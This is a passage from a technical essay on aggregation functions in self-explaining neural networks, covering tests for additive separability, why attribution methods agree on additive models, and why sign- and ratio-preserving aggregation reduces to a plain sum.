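so the product is additively separable in s and d, though not in z_1 and z_2. Whether a model contains interactions therefore depends partly on which concepts its designer chose. Few people would find "wheels minus headlights" a helpful concept, so this is not much of a loophole, but it does mean that non-interaction is no virtue unless the concepts themselves make sense.

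### The condition on mixed derivatives

For smooth functions, calculus gives an exact criterion. Suppose g has continuous second derivatives on a box, meaning that each contribution can take any value in some interval whatever the others are. Then g is completely additively separable exactly when

∂²g/∂z_i∂z_j = 0

for every pair of different concepts i and j, at every point of the box.

One direction follows from differentiating twice. If g has the additive form, its slope with respect to z_i is φ_i′(z_i). This depends only on z_i, so its derivative with respect to any other z_j is zero.

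For the other direction, suppose that all the mixed derivatives are zero. Then the slope ∂g/∂z_i stays the same when any other argument moves, so it is a function of z_i alone, say p_i(z_i). Choose a point b in the box and go from b to z by changing one argument at a time. Changing the i-th argument from b_i to z_i changes g by the integral of p_i between those two values, wherever the other arguments happen to be at that moment. Adding up the k steps gives

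g(z) = g(b) + ∫_{b_1}^{z_1} p_1(t) dt + … + ∫_{b_k}^{z_k} p_k(t) dt

This is the additive form, with c = g(b) and the integrals as the functions φ_i.

The box is necessary. On a U-shaped region, let g be zero along the bottom and in the right arm, and let it rise smoothly with height in the left arm. The mixed derivative is zero everywhere, but height affects g only in the left arm. An aggregation function normally accepts any k numbers, so its domain is a box even if the training data fill only an odd-shaped part of it.

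The derivatives must also be zero at every point. If the aggregation multiplies the contributions of wheels, headlights and grass, the mixed derivative with respect to wheels and headlights is the contribution of grass. A check using only photographs without grass, where that contribution is zero, would therefore miss the interaction between wheels and headlights.

### A test that needs no derivatives

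A similar criterion works for any function, smooth or not. Take two values a and a′ of one contribution and two values b and b′ of another, hold everything else fixed, and compute

g(a, b) − g(a′, b) − g(a, b′) + g(a′, b′)

The first two terms give the effect of moving the first contribution from a′ to a when the second contribution is b. The other two subtract the effect of the same change when the second contribution is b′. The result is how much one concept's effect depends on the other, in the units of the output.

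If g is additively separable, everything cancels and the result is zero. Conversely, if the result is zero for all choices of the four values, setting a′ and b′ to zero gives

g(a, b) = g(a, 0) + g(0, b) − g(0, 0)

which is a function of a plus a function of b plus a constant. With more concepts, every pair has to pass the test at every setting of the rest.

Suppose wheels contribute 2 to some photograph and headlights contribute 3, and compare these values with a baseline of 0:

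- Sum: 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0
- Product: 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6
- Maximum: 3 − 3 − 2 + 0 = −2

With the product, the two concepts together contribute 6 more than the sum of their separate effects. With the maximum, they contribute 2 less, because wheels add nothing once headlights contribute 3.

A nonzero result proves that the concepts interact, but a single zero doesn't rule out an interaction. For example, if the comparison values are 1 for wheels and 2.5 for headlights, the maximum gives 3 − 3 − 2.5 + 2.5 = 0, because the headlights value is larger than the wheels value in all four terms.

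Taking the maximum of two contributions makes them interact, but derivatives almost never show it. The mixed derivative is zero everywhere except where the contributions are equal, and there it does not exist. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, have the same problem because they are piecewise linear. For this reason, *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020), which describes a program that searches for formulas that describe data, recommends smooth activation functions for its derivative-based test.

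### How well the tests work on learned functions

Inspection is enough when g is a hand-written formula, but tests become useful when g is learned, for instance a small network.

Khoo, Low and Bressan (2023), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, compared eight tests. They built 3,744 functions of two or three variables from simple pieces such as sines, logarithms and powers. Half were additively separable. They trained a small network with smooth activations to imitate each function, measured the interaction in the network, and classified the function as separable if the average interaction fell below a threshold.

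| Measure of interaction | Accuracy | Seconds per network |
|---|---|---|
| Four-term difference, all pairs of test points | 87% | 48 |
| The same, divided by the distances between points | 76% | 52 |
| Four-term difference, each point against the median | 73% | 0.003 |
| The same, divided by the distances | 66% | 0.003 |
| Mixed derivatives, computed in four ways | 63% | 0.0025 to 136 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so 63% is poor. Khoo and colleagues set each threshold so that there were no false positives. If a positive is a function classified as separable, then every error was a separable function that the test missed. In that case, the best test identified about 73% of the separable functions, and the derivatives only about 27%. All the accuracies may also be too high, since the thresholds seem to have been set on the same functions used to measure accuracy.

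Khoo and colleagues explain the ranking by distance. A derivative measures only the effect of tiny changes, while the best test compares points that lie far apart, where an interaction can have a larger effect. Their example, xy, is an odd choice because its mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. A smooth approximation to the maximum would be a better example because its mixed derivative is close to zero except near the line where the two arguments are equal.

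Derivatives of learned functions can also be inaccurate. According to *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026), testing whether a mixed derivative is zero becomes unreliable once second derivatives are off by about 10%. The paper proposes a network whose mixed derivatives are more accurate than those of ordinary dense networks by a median factor of roughly 1,200, or 370 if the ordinary networks get an extra round of refinement.

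Some tests rescale the derivative to make a common threshold possible. *AI Feynman 2.0* uses

S = |f_xy|² / (|f_xx f_yy| + |f_xy|²)

where the subscripts denote second derivatives, and accepts separability if the median of S over the data is below 0.1. For the product xy the score is 1. For a plain sum it is 0/0, because all the second derivatives of a sum are zero, so anyone who applied the score to an aggregation function would need a rule for the simplest case.

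Auditing g is easier than the task Khoo and colleagues faced. They studied an unknown function through an imperfect copy, which may be slightly non-separable even if the function is separable. An auditor can evaluate g itself, so any four-term difference larger than rounding error proves an interaction. The size of the difference also indicates whether the interaction matters. A difference of 0.001 in a score of 5, for example, hardly matters.

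### Why attribution methods agree on an additive function

Attribution methods divide a prediction among the inputs, often in different ways. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of this disagreement disappears if g is additively separable.

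Replace the contribution z_i by its baseline b_i and leave the others alone. The constant and the terms for the other concepts cancel, so the output falls by

φ_i(z_i) − φ_i(b_i)

No other contribution appears in this expression, so the concept has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Removing two concepts together changes the output by the sum of their separate effects. For a plain sum with baseline zero, the effect of a concept is its contribution z_i.

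The expression above is the credit that concept i receives under the removal method. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call this method Occlusion-1 when it sets one input at a time to zero. Other methods compute the same number in different ways.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. To compute the Shapley value of concept i, we start with every concept at its baseline and change the concepts to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the output changes when we change concept i. The Shapley value is the average of that change in output over all possible orders. If g is additive, the change is φ_i(z_i) − φ_i(b_i) in every order, so the Shapley value is also φ_i(z_i) − φ_i(b_i).

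The average also takes much less computation. Exact Shapley values generally require the output for every subset of concepts, which means about a million evaluations for 20 concepts. If g is additive, 21 evaluations are enough, one for the original output and one for the removal of each concept.

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, move all the contributions together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values and average the slope along the way:

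(z_i − b_i) ∫_0^1 ∂g/∂z_i (b + α(z − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual values. With an additive g, the slope is φ_i′(b_i + α(z_i − b_i)). Substituting t = b_i + α(z_i − b_i) gives the integral of φ_i′(t) from b_i to z_i, which is again φ_i(z_i) − φ_i(b_i). A curved path between the same end points would give the same result, because the slope depends only on the concept's own position. For functions in general, as Sarpong and Commey explain, the path affects how the credit is divided but not the total.

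Gradient times input is the exception. It multiplies z_i by the slope at the actual input and so gives z_iφ_i′(z_i). With baseline zero, agreement with the other methods requires

zφ_i′(z) = φ_i(z) − φ_i(0)

for every z. Divide the right-hand side by z and call the result r(z), which is the average slope between 0 and z. The equation implies that the derivative of r is zero, so r is constant on each side of zero. If φ_i has a derivative at zero, the two constants must be equal, and φ_i(z) = φ_i(0) + mz for some number m. Gradient times input therefore agrees for all inputs only if φ_i is linear, apart from a possible constant and from functions with a kink at zero, such as max(0, z).

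Gradient times input can greatly overstate or understate a concept's effect. If φ_i(z) = z³, a contribution of 2 has an effect of 8, but gradient times input gives 2 × 12 = 24. If φ_i(z) = 1 − e^(−z), which levels off, a contribution of 3 has an effect of 0.95, but gradient times input gives only 0.15. Kůr and colleagues show that three measures of a concept's contribution agree on affine functions. Two of them, removing a concept and adding it alone, agree on all additive functions, even nonlinear ones. Only gradient times input needs linearity to agree with the others.

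### Dividing the credit for an interaction

With wheels at 2, headlights at 3 and baseline zero, the methods assign these credits, listed in the order wheels, headlights:

| Method | Sum | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the concept alone | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Removing the concept | 2, 3 | 6, 6 | 0, 1 |
| Shapley values | 2, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 2, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
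| Gradient times input | 2, 3 | 6, 6 | 0, 3 |
| Output to be explained | 5 | 6 | 3 |

For the product, removing either concept reduces the output from 6 to 0, so each is credited with 6, for a total of 12. Shapley values avoid this double counting by averaging each concept's contribution over both orders in which the concepts can be added. Whichever concept is added first contributes 0 and the second contributes 6, so wheels and headlights each get 3.

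The numbers differ because the slopes differ. Ancona and colleagues point out that removal also multiplies an input by an average slope, but with only that input changing. The slope of the product with respect to wheels is the contribution of headlights, which is 3 while wheels are being removed, 1.5 on average while both contributions grow from zero, and 0 while wheels are added alone. Multiplying these slopes by the wheels' contribution of 2 gives 6, 3 and 0. With an additive function, all three methods give the same number because the slope for wheels does not depend on the contribution of headlights.

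Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) prove in *GRANITE* that if methods represent absent features in the same way, then adding alone, Shapley values and removal can differ only by interaction terms. With two concepts, each method credits a concept with its effect when added alone plus a share of the four-term difference. Adding alone includes none of this difference, Shapley values include half, and removal includes all of it. For the product, the difference is 6, so the three methods give credits of 0, 3 and 6. For the maximum, it is −2, so wheels receive 2, 1 and 0.

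*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider range of methods, which differ in how they allocate variables' independent and interaction effects. None of these allocations is a mistake. Sarpong and Commey show that the credit each input receives can change even when the method stays the same. For a product of two inputs that both equal 1, integrated gradients give each input 1/2 if the baseline is (0, 0), but give all the credit to the second input if the baseline is (1, 0). With an additive g, changing the baseline for wheels never changes the credit for headlights.

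The agreement assumes that the baseline for one concept does not depend on the others. Some methods break this assumption by replacing an absent feature with what one would expect given the features that are present. Herbinger and colleagues give the example of a model that contains the terms X_3 + 2X_4, where X_3 and X_4 are correlated. Under this kind of replacement, X_4 receives credit for 2X_4 and also for what it reveals about X_3, although the two do not interact in the model. This doesn't happen if each absent feature is replaced independently of the rest. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that Shapley values then recover the component functions of an additive model, even when the features are strongly dependent.

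The second limit is that software often approximates these quantities. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) answers its title question with a nuanced "no". It attributes the failures to the explainers' assumptions, such as independent features, and to settings that users have to tune for each model and data set. This is not a serious problem for a SENN with a plain sum, because anyone can read the contributions from the model without an explainer.

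### The objection that real concepts interact

Many relationships are not additive. Wheels and headlights together may be much better evidence of a vehicle than either alone, and an explanation that lists them separately would then hide the importance of the combination.

Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) demonstrate the danger in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. It predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex and ticket class, and gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96.4% probability of survival. Gosiewska and Biecek explained this prediction with several methods, including Break Down, SHAP and LIME. Break Down adds the features one at a time in a chosen order, SHAP is a widely used implementation of Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the forest's behaviour for passengers similar to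 the boy. The table gives the effects in percentage points, except for LIME's figures, which measure only relative importance.

| Explanation | Sex | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break Down: sex, class, age | −19 | −7 | +81 |
| Break Down: sex, age, class | −19 | +48 | +27 |
| SHAP | −9 | +24 | +41 |
| LIME | +41 | −3 | −16 |

Second class counts against the boy in one order and strongly for him in another. SHAP and LIME disagree about the sign of all three features. Anyone who saw only one row of this table would form a confident and possibly wrong idea of what the forest does.

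The four-term difference measures the interaction behind the two Break Down rows. After the method accounts for the boy's sex, class alone changes the average prediction by −6.6 points, age alone by 26.6, and the two together by 74.6. The interaction is therefore 74.6 − 26.6 + 6.6 = 54.6 points, which is larger than either separate effect. Being two years old helped a boy much more in second class than elsewhere.

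Averaging over orders does not solve the problem. As *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) acknowledges, scores for single features cannot represent an interaction directly and have to divide its impact among the features. Bordt and von Luxburg show that when the Shapley value of age is plotted against age for an additive model, all the points lie on one curve. For an income classifier with interactions, the points scatter around a curve, because people of the same age receive different scores depending on their other features.

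How often this happens is less clear. Gosiewska and Biecek used a version of Break Down that looks for interactions between pairs of features to explain 5,600 predictions, 50 from each of four models on 28 data sets. They write that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to 2,036, or 36%. For random forests the share is 51%.

The detector also produces false positives. It reported interactions in 205 of the 1,400 explanations for models built from single-split trees, which cannot represent interactions. Nearly all of these came from four data sets, and Gosiewska and Biecek attribute them to correlated features. If the explained output was a probability, the choice of scale may also have contributed. Boosted trees usually add up on the log-odds scale, and converting log-odds to probabilities creates interactions that a change of scale would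 remove. Even allowing for these false positives, interactions are common enough to make the objection serious.

### Restricting the model instead of summarising it

The Titanic explanations mislead because they present a non-additive model as an additive list of contributions. Requiring g to be additively separable restricts the model itself. If g is a sum, the list of contributions is the calculation that g performs, so no interaction inside g can be lost. Gosiewska and Biecek make this point when they observe that, for an additive model, Break Down gives the same contributions in every order. In their title, they warn about additive explanations of non-additive models, and one way to heed that warning is to use an additive model.

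This answers the charge that the explanation misrepresents g. It does not make the interactions in the world go away. An additive function that matched the forest's average predictions for male passengers (21.8%), for those in second class (15.2%) and for those aged two (48.4%) would have to give the boy

15.2 + 48.4 − 21.8 = 41.8%

instead of 96.4%. A reader could follow every step of this calculation and still get a bad prediction. Training would look for a better compromise, but with fixed effects for age and class it could not reproduce all four numbers. The requirement thus exchanges a possibly misleading explanation for a possibly inaccurate model, and whether that is a good bargain depends on how much accuracy it costs in practice.

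Another option is to allow a few interactions and show them. Gosiewska and Biecek's method lists age and class as a single item that raises the boy's chance of survival by 53.5 points. Bordt and von Luxburg note that many people consider additive models with interactions between two or three features interpretable, because one can plot the component functions. I find this reasonable when the interactions are few and known. But 20 concepts form 190 pairs, and Gosiewska and Biecek concede that explanations with interactions may be harder to understand. A SENN explanation also cannot include interaction terms, because it consists of one pair of numbers per concept.

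The non-interaction requirement applies only inside the aggregation function g. The relevances θ_i(x) can depend on the whole input, so one concept may still influence another's weight before the contributions are summed.

An attribution can also be faithful to the model without being faithful to the world. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) argues that a linear model and a tree-based one can make identical predictions on held-out data and still yield different attributions, because the linear model's attribution for one feature cannot depend on the value of another. For example, suppose that wheels (z_1) and headlights (z_2) are each either present (1) or absent (0), and that every available photograph shows both or neither. The product z_1z_2 and the average (z_1 + z_2)/2 then agree on every photograph, since both equal 1 when the two parts are present and 0 when they are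 absent. Removing wheels from a photograph that shows both lowers the product by 1 and the average by 0.5. Each number is correct for its own model, but the photographs cannot show whether the output for wheels without headlights should be 0.5 or 0.

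## What does preserving sign and size require, and which functions meet all three conditions?

The sum of squares ignores the order of the concepts and keeps them from interacting, but it can still move the output in the wrong direction. For the vehicle photograph, with contributions of 1.8 for wheels, −0.5 for grass and 0.6 for headlights, it gives 3.24 + 0.25 + 0.36 = 3.85. Removing grass lowers this to 3.6, so grass counts in favour of "vehicle" although its contribution is negative.

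The third requirement of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola excludes such functions by requiring g to preserve both the sign and the relative magnitude of each concept's impact. Getting the sign wrong can reverse the meaning of an explanation. In one example, a SENN misclassified a deer as a ship, and the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". With the sign reversed, the background would seem to have counted in favor of "deer".

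### Why a non-negative slope is too weak

The formal condition on signs is P2, under which the slope ∂g/∂z_i is never negative. To see what this achieves, move one contribution from its baseline of 0 to its actual value z_i and hold the others fixed. The output changes by

∫_0^{z_i} ∂g/∂z_i dt

where t runs through the values of the i-th contribution. If the slope is never negative, the integral is at least 0 for a positive contribution and at most 0 for a negative one. No contribution can then push the output the wrong way, whatever values the others have. The argument does not use additivity, so P2 gives this protection even if the concepts interact.

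Cotter and colleagues want the same kind of guarantee for their model of product sales. They constrain it so that a better star rating never lowers predicted sales, however complicated the rest of the model is.

But a contribution that never moves the output in the wrong direction may not move it at all. A function that returns 7 for every photograph satisfies P2 because all its slopes are zero. It is also additively separable, so Definition 3.3 admits it as an aggregation function, although its output doesn't depend on the concepts.

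A more plausible example is the sum of max(0, z_i), which replaces negative contributions with zero. The photograph then scores 1.8 + 0 + 0.6 = 2.4. The explanation still lists the pair (0.5, −1) for grass, so a reader will think that grass lowered the score by 0.5, but removing grass would not change the score. Squaring each max(0, z_i) gives the function a slope at zero, which it otherwise lacks, but grass still contributes nothing.

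Learned functions can also have flat stretches. The curve learned by Cotter and colleagues' model treats two-star reviews as just as bad as one-star reviews and does not distinguish between reviews of fewer than 25 words. This is useful information in their case because anyone can look at the curve. A SENN explanation does not include g, so its readers cannot tell which differences g ignores.

Strict monotonicity solves the problem. If the output always rises when one contribution rises and the others stay the same, then every positive contribution raises the output and every negative one lowers it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's poster describes g as "increasing" in each z_i, which is ambiguous. The word sounds stricter than the paper's condition that the slope be at least 0, but Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, distinguishes nondecreasing from strictly increasing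 functions and uses plain "increasing" for the nondecreasing kind. Marcinkevičs and Vogt's version of P2 requires a slope above 0, which is clear but slightly too strong, because it excludes strictly increasing functions such as z³, whose slope at zero is 0.

Marichal also defines unanimously increasing functions, which never decrease when an argument increases, but are only required to increase when all their arguments do. The maximum is one example. This condition is too weak for explaining single concepts, because the contribution of headlights could rise from 0.6 to 1.7 without changing a maximum of 1.8.

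Preserving signs requires slightly less than strict monotonicity when the baseline is fixed at zero. Suppose g sums φ(t) = t/(1 + t²) over all contributions. Every positive contribution raises the output, but a contribution of 1 raises it by 0.5 and a contribution of 3 by only 0.3. If the baseline is 1 instead, increasing the contribution to 3 lowers the output. Strict monotonicity gives the right sign for every baseline.

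### Reading the sign of a relevance

Strict monotonicity preserves the sign of a concept's contribution, but not the sign of its relevance. Suppose a concept is a person's age, rescaled so that the average is 0, with a relevance of 0.5. If someone younger than average has an activation of −1.2, the contribution is 0.5 × −1.2 = −0.6, so a positive relevance lowers the output. The sign of a relevance shows whether the concept counted for or against the prediction only if the activation cannot be negative.

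The relevance is still informative when activations are negative, but it measures something different from the contribution. If the relevances are constant and g is a plain sum, θ_i is the slope of the output with respect to h_i. A relevance of 0.5 then means that the output rises with age, while a contribution of −0.6 means that this person's age lowers the output by 0.6 compared with an average age.

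Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had negative activations in their benchmark tables. In the recidivism data, however, they rescaled the number of prior offences to between 0 and 1, so the column's relevance has the same sign as its contribution for anyone with a prior offence.

The distinction also affects how they test explanations. They remove each concept, record how much the predicted probability falls, and correlate these changes with the relevances. If we apply the same test to the score of a plain sum, each change equals θ_i(x)h_i(x), so the correlation can be below 1 even when the model does exactly what its explanation implies. For the photograph, the relevances are 2, −1 and 3, the changes are 1.8, −0.5 and 0.6, and their correlation is 0.70. If the activation of headlights were −0.2 instead of 0.2, the correlation would be 0.24. Correlating the changes with the contributions would give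 1 in both cases.

Inconsistent names add to the confusion. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a review of methods, uses "influence score" for the product z_i, whereas Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it for θ_i(x). *MACE* (2020), which describes a tool for explaining image classifiers, uses "relevance" for a contribution. The tool adds up these relevances and passes the total through an increasing S-shaped function, so a positive relevance raises the predicted probability and a negative one lowers it.

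### Models that exclude negative values

Many designers exclude negative activations, usually because they doubt that a negative amount of a concept means anything. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) build text classifiers that end in a linear layer over concept activations, and they set negative activations to zero before this layer. They argue that a negative activation could mean either that the concept is absent or that the text expresses its opposite. For example, a negative activation for "friendly service" could come from a restaurant review that never mentions the staff or from one that complains about them. The linear layer's weights can still be negative, so a concept can count against a class, and the sign of its weight shows this.

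Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. The CLIP model represents images and texts as vectors in a common space. SpLiCE approximates an image's vector by a combination of a few words and two-word phrases. It allows only non-negative amounts of each, because a concept such as "tiger" has no opposite that a negative amount could represent, as "night" might for "day". Bhalla and colleagues also found that the vectors of antonyms are not negatives of each other in CLIP, so their vocabulary of 15,000 concepts includes antonyms as separate entries.

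Two concept bottleneck models, VLG-CBM and the older LF-CBM, normalise concept values before the last layer, so some become negative (*VLG-CBM*, 2024). *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) is therefore too general when it treats non-negative concept values as common to concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders. It includes LF-CBM among its examples.

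The explanations from these two models put "NOT" in front of a concept with a negative value. This works arithmetically, because changing both signs leaves the contribution the same:

(−θ_i)(−h_i) = θ_ih_i

"Striped wings" with an activation of −0.8 and a weight of −2 becomes "NOT striped wings" with an activation of 0.8 and a weight of 2. On a set of bird photographs, negated concepts made up 23.10% of the five largest contributions to each prediction for LF-CBM, but only 0.56% for VLG-CBM. "NOT" may be the wrong word if the normalisation subtracts an average, because a negative value may then only mean that the concept is weaker than usual.

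*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that compares an image with a text, such as a class name. The model measures each concept in both and multiplies the two values to get the concept's contribution, with the text value serving as the relevance. Both values can be negative, so the model sets negative values to zero before multiplying. Without this step, a photograph with a negative value for "fur" would get a positive contribution from "fur" towards any text that also had a negative value for it.

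Shi and colleagues then add only the n largest contributions, so that each prediction depends on few concepts. This aggregation is permutation invariant and never falls when a contribution rises, but a contribution outside the top n has no effect. It also lets concepts interact. If n = 2 and the contributions are 1.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 2.4. Removing the second concept brings in the third and lowers the total to 2.3, so the second concept has an effect of only 0.1. If the third contribution were zero, that effect would be 0.6.

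Other designers restrict the weights. PIP-Net is an image classifier that compares parts of an image with learned visual patterns called prototypes and adds up the match scores using non-negative weights. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) likens this to a scoring sheet on which prototypes can only add evidence for a class, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) says the purpose is "positive reasoning". *PIPNet3D* (2024) applies the design to detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Its match scores lie between 0 and 1, so activations, weights and contributions are all non-negative.

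Such a model cannot get a sign wrong, but it also cannot represent evidence against a class. Grass could not lower the score for "vehicle", only raise the score for another class, such as "meadow", and a user would have to compare the two explanations to notice. ProtoPNet, another prototype model, allows negative evidence. According to *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024), it connects each prototype to its own class with a weight of 1 and to all other classes with a weight of −0.5.

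*Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (2018) proposes forcing concept weights to be positive only in applications that require a positive relationship between the concepts and the prediction. This seems better than always requiring positive weights, since some concepts should count against a prediction.

### Deriving the functions that remain

Suppose g accepts any k real numbers and has the additive form c + φ_1(z_1) + … + φ_k(z_k). We can move constants from the φ_i into c so that φ_i(0) = 0. The effect of concept i, measured from a baseline of zero, is then φ_i(z_i).

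Permutation invariance makes all these functions equal. If contribution i is t and all the others are zero, the output is c + φ_i(t). If contribution j is t instead, the output is c + φ_j(t). The two inputs differ only in order, so φ_i(t) = φ_j(t) for every t, and a single function φ remains:

g(z_1, …, z_k) = c + φ(z_1) + … + φ(z_k)

This is the Deep Sets form with a ρ that only adds a constant. Strict monotonicity then requires φ to be strictly increasing.

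Many functions still qualify. One leaves positive contributions unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. It preserves every sign, but grass lowers the score by only 0.005, which is hardly better than ignoring it. The requirement on relative magnitude has to exclude functions like this, and it has two possible readings.

On the weaker reading, a contribution with a larger absolute value must have an effect with a larger absolute value. Strict monotonicity does not ensure this. With φ(t) = e^t − 1, contributions of 1 and −1.5 have effects of 1.72 and −0.78, so the contribution with the smaller absolute value has the effect with the larger one.

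Preserving the order of absolute sizes forces a continuous φ to treat positive and negative contributions symmetrically. Take a positive number t and a slightly larger number s. Since −s is larger in size than t, and s is larger in size than −t, we need

−φ(−s) > φ(t) and φ(s) > −φ(−t)

As s shrinks towards t, continuity gives −φ(−t) ≥ φ(t) and φ(t) ≥ −φ(−t), so φ(−t) = −φ(t), which means that φ is odd. (Without the convention φ(0) = 0, the odd function is φ(t) − φ(0).) Conversely, every odd and strictly increasing φ preserves the order of sizes. Continuity is needed because a function that jumps at 1 and −1 can preserve this order and still give those two values effects of different sizes.

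**Ratio.** A reader who sees contributions of 1.8 and 0.6 will probably conclude that wheels mattered three times as much as headlights. For such conclusions to be right in general, φ must satisfy

φ(s)/φ(t) = s/t

for all s and t other than zero. Then φ(s)/s = φ(t)/t, so φ(t)/t is the same number a for every t, and φ(t) = at. Preserving signs requires a to be positive. The only functions left are

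g(z_1, …, z_k) = c + a(z_1 + … + z_k), with a > 0

This step does not need continuity. The sum has a = 1 and the mean has a = 1/k. When a = 1, each contribution equals its effect. For other values of a, the contributions are right only relative to each other.

The sum of cubes shows how much the two readings differ. Cubing is odd and strictly increasing, so it passes every step except the last. The effects for the photograph are 5.83 for wheels, −0.125 for grass and 0.216 for headlights. Cubing preserves the signs and the ranking, but it makes wheels matter 27 times as much as headlights instead of three times.

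Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not say which reading they mean. They write that the coefficients of a linear regression give a "quantitative" contribution, which suggests they mean ratios. Definition 3.3 guarantees neither reading, because P1 and P2 also allow the function that multiplies negative contributions by 0.01.

### Why ratios are the better reading

Marichal distinguishes ordinal scales, on which numbers show only order, from ratio scales, which have a true zero and an arbitrary unit, like weight in kilograms or pounds. "Three times as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale. Contributions seem to be on a ratio scale, since zero means the concept is absent or has no weight.

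If contributions conveyed only an order, adding them up would be hard to justify. The vehicle photograph's contributions sum to 1.9, while a second photograph with contributions of 1, 1 and 0 scores higher, at 2. Cubing all the contributions keeps their order but reverses the ranking, because the first photograph now scores 5.92 and the second still scores 2. For ordinal scales, Marichal recommends functions that only compare values, such as the median, which would rank the second photograph higher both before and after cubing. But the median lets concepts interact, so it violates the second requirement.

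On an intermediate reading, the ratio of two effects may differ from the ratio of the contributions but must not depend on their unit. Among odd, strictly increasing functions, only powers of the absolute size, with the sign put back, satisfy this. If we double all the contributions, the sum of cubes still gives wheels 27 times the effect of headlights, but with φ(t) = t + t³ the ratio changes from 9.4 to 17.2. Marichal reports a similar result for a broad class of means of positive numbers, where independence of the unit leaves only the geometric mean and means based on powers. A reader would still have to know the power to interpret the list.

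Requiring a plain sum costs less than one might expect, because the relevances can absorb a curved φ much as they can absorb fixed weights. For the sum of cubes, define new relevances

θ′_i(x) = θ_i(x)³h_i(x)²

Multiplying by h_i(x) gives the cube of the old contribution, so a plain sum of the new contributions makes the same predictions. The relevances for the photograph become 6.48, −0.25 and 1.08, and the explanation now shows the true effects. In general, the new relevance is φ(θ_i(x)h_i(x))/h_i(x) wherever the activation is not zero. If φ is smooth, this approaches φ′(0)θ_i(x) as the activation approaches zero. If φ is the cube root, the new relevance grows without limit as the activation approaches zero, which violates the stability condition on θ.

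Marichal also reports a theorem that starts from different assumptions and ends close to the additive form. Suppose a function is continuous, strictly increasing and associative, which means that one can combine the first two of three arguments and then add in the third, or begin with the last two, and get the same result. On suitable intervals, it then has the form

f^(−1)(f(z_1) + … + f(z_k))

for some continuous, strictly monotone f. Permutation invariance follows automatically. The identity f(t) = t gives the sum, and for positive numbers the logarithm gives the product. The inverse function at the end can therefore bring back interactions that the sum inside does not contain.

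### Comparing the candidates

The table lists the effect of setting each concept's contribution to zero, in the order wheels, grass, headlights. The weights in the fourth row are 1, 1 and 4. The logistic function turns the sum into a probability. The last column shows whether, for all possible contributions, the effects keep the ratios of the contributions, only the order of their absolute sizes, or neither.

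| Aggregation | Effects | Permutation invariant | No interaction | Right signs | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.8, −0.5, 0.6 | yes | yes | yes | ratios |
| Mean | 0.6, −0.17, 0.2 | yes | yes | yes | ratios |
| Sum of cubes | 5.83, −0.13, 0.22 | yes | yes | yes | order |
| Unequal positive weights | 1.8, −0.5, 2.4 | no | yes | yes | neither |
| Sum plus maximum | 3.0, −0.5, 0.6 | yes | no | yes | neither |
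| Logistic of the sum | 0.34, −0.05, 0.08 | yes | no | yes | neither |
| Sum of squares | 3.24, 0.25, 0.36 | yes | yes | no | order |
| Sum of max(0, z_i) | 1.8, 0, 0.6 | yes | yes | no | neither |
| Maximum | 1.2, 0, 0 | yes | no | no | neither |
| Product | −0.54, −0.54, −0.54 | yes | no | no | neither |

Permutation invariance, non-interaction and sign preservation are independent, since a function can meet any two without meeting the third. The weighted sum has no interactions and preserves signs, but it depends on the order of the concepts. The sum plus the maximum ignores order and preserves signs, but the effect of wheels depends on how large the other contributions are. The sum of squares ignores order and has no interactions, but it makes the negative contribution of grass positive, so grass counts as evidence for a vehicle.

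The sum plus the maximum ranks the three concepts in this photograph correctly by size, but it can fail in other cases. Contributions of 1 and −1.1 would have effects of 2 and −1.1, so the contribution that is smaller in size would have the larger effect.

If the third requirement includes preserving relative size, permutation invariance becomes redundant for additive functions. Preserving ratios means that equal contributions from two concepts have equal effects, so φ_i(t) = φ_j(t) for every t. If every φ_i is continuous and preserves sign, preserving the order of sizes is enough to prove this equality, by the same argument that showed φ to be odd. Definition 3.3 doesn't state permutation invariance, and it doesn't imply it in this way either, because it doesn't require relative size to be preserved.

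Signs still need separate protection, because the negative of the sum keeps all the ratios and reverses every effect. Non-interaction does not become redundant either. For two concepts, take

g(z_1, z_2) = (z_1 + z_2)(z_1² + z_2²)

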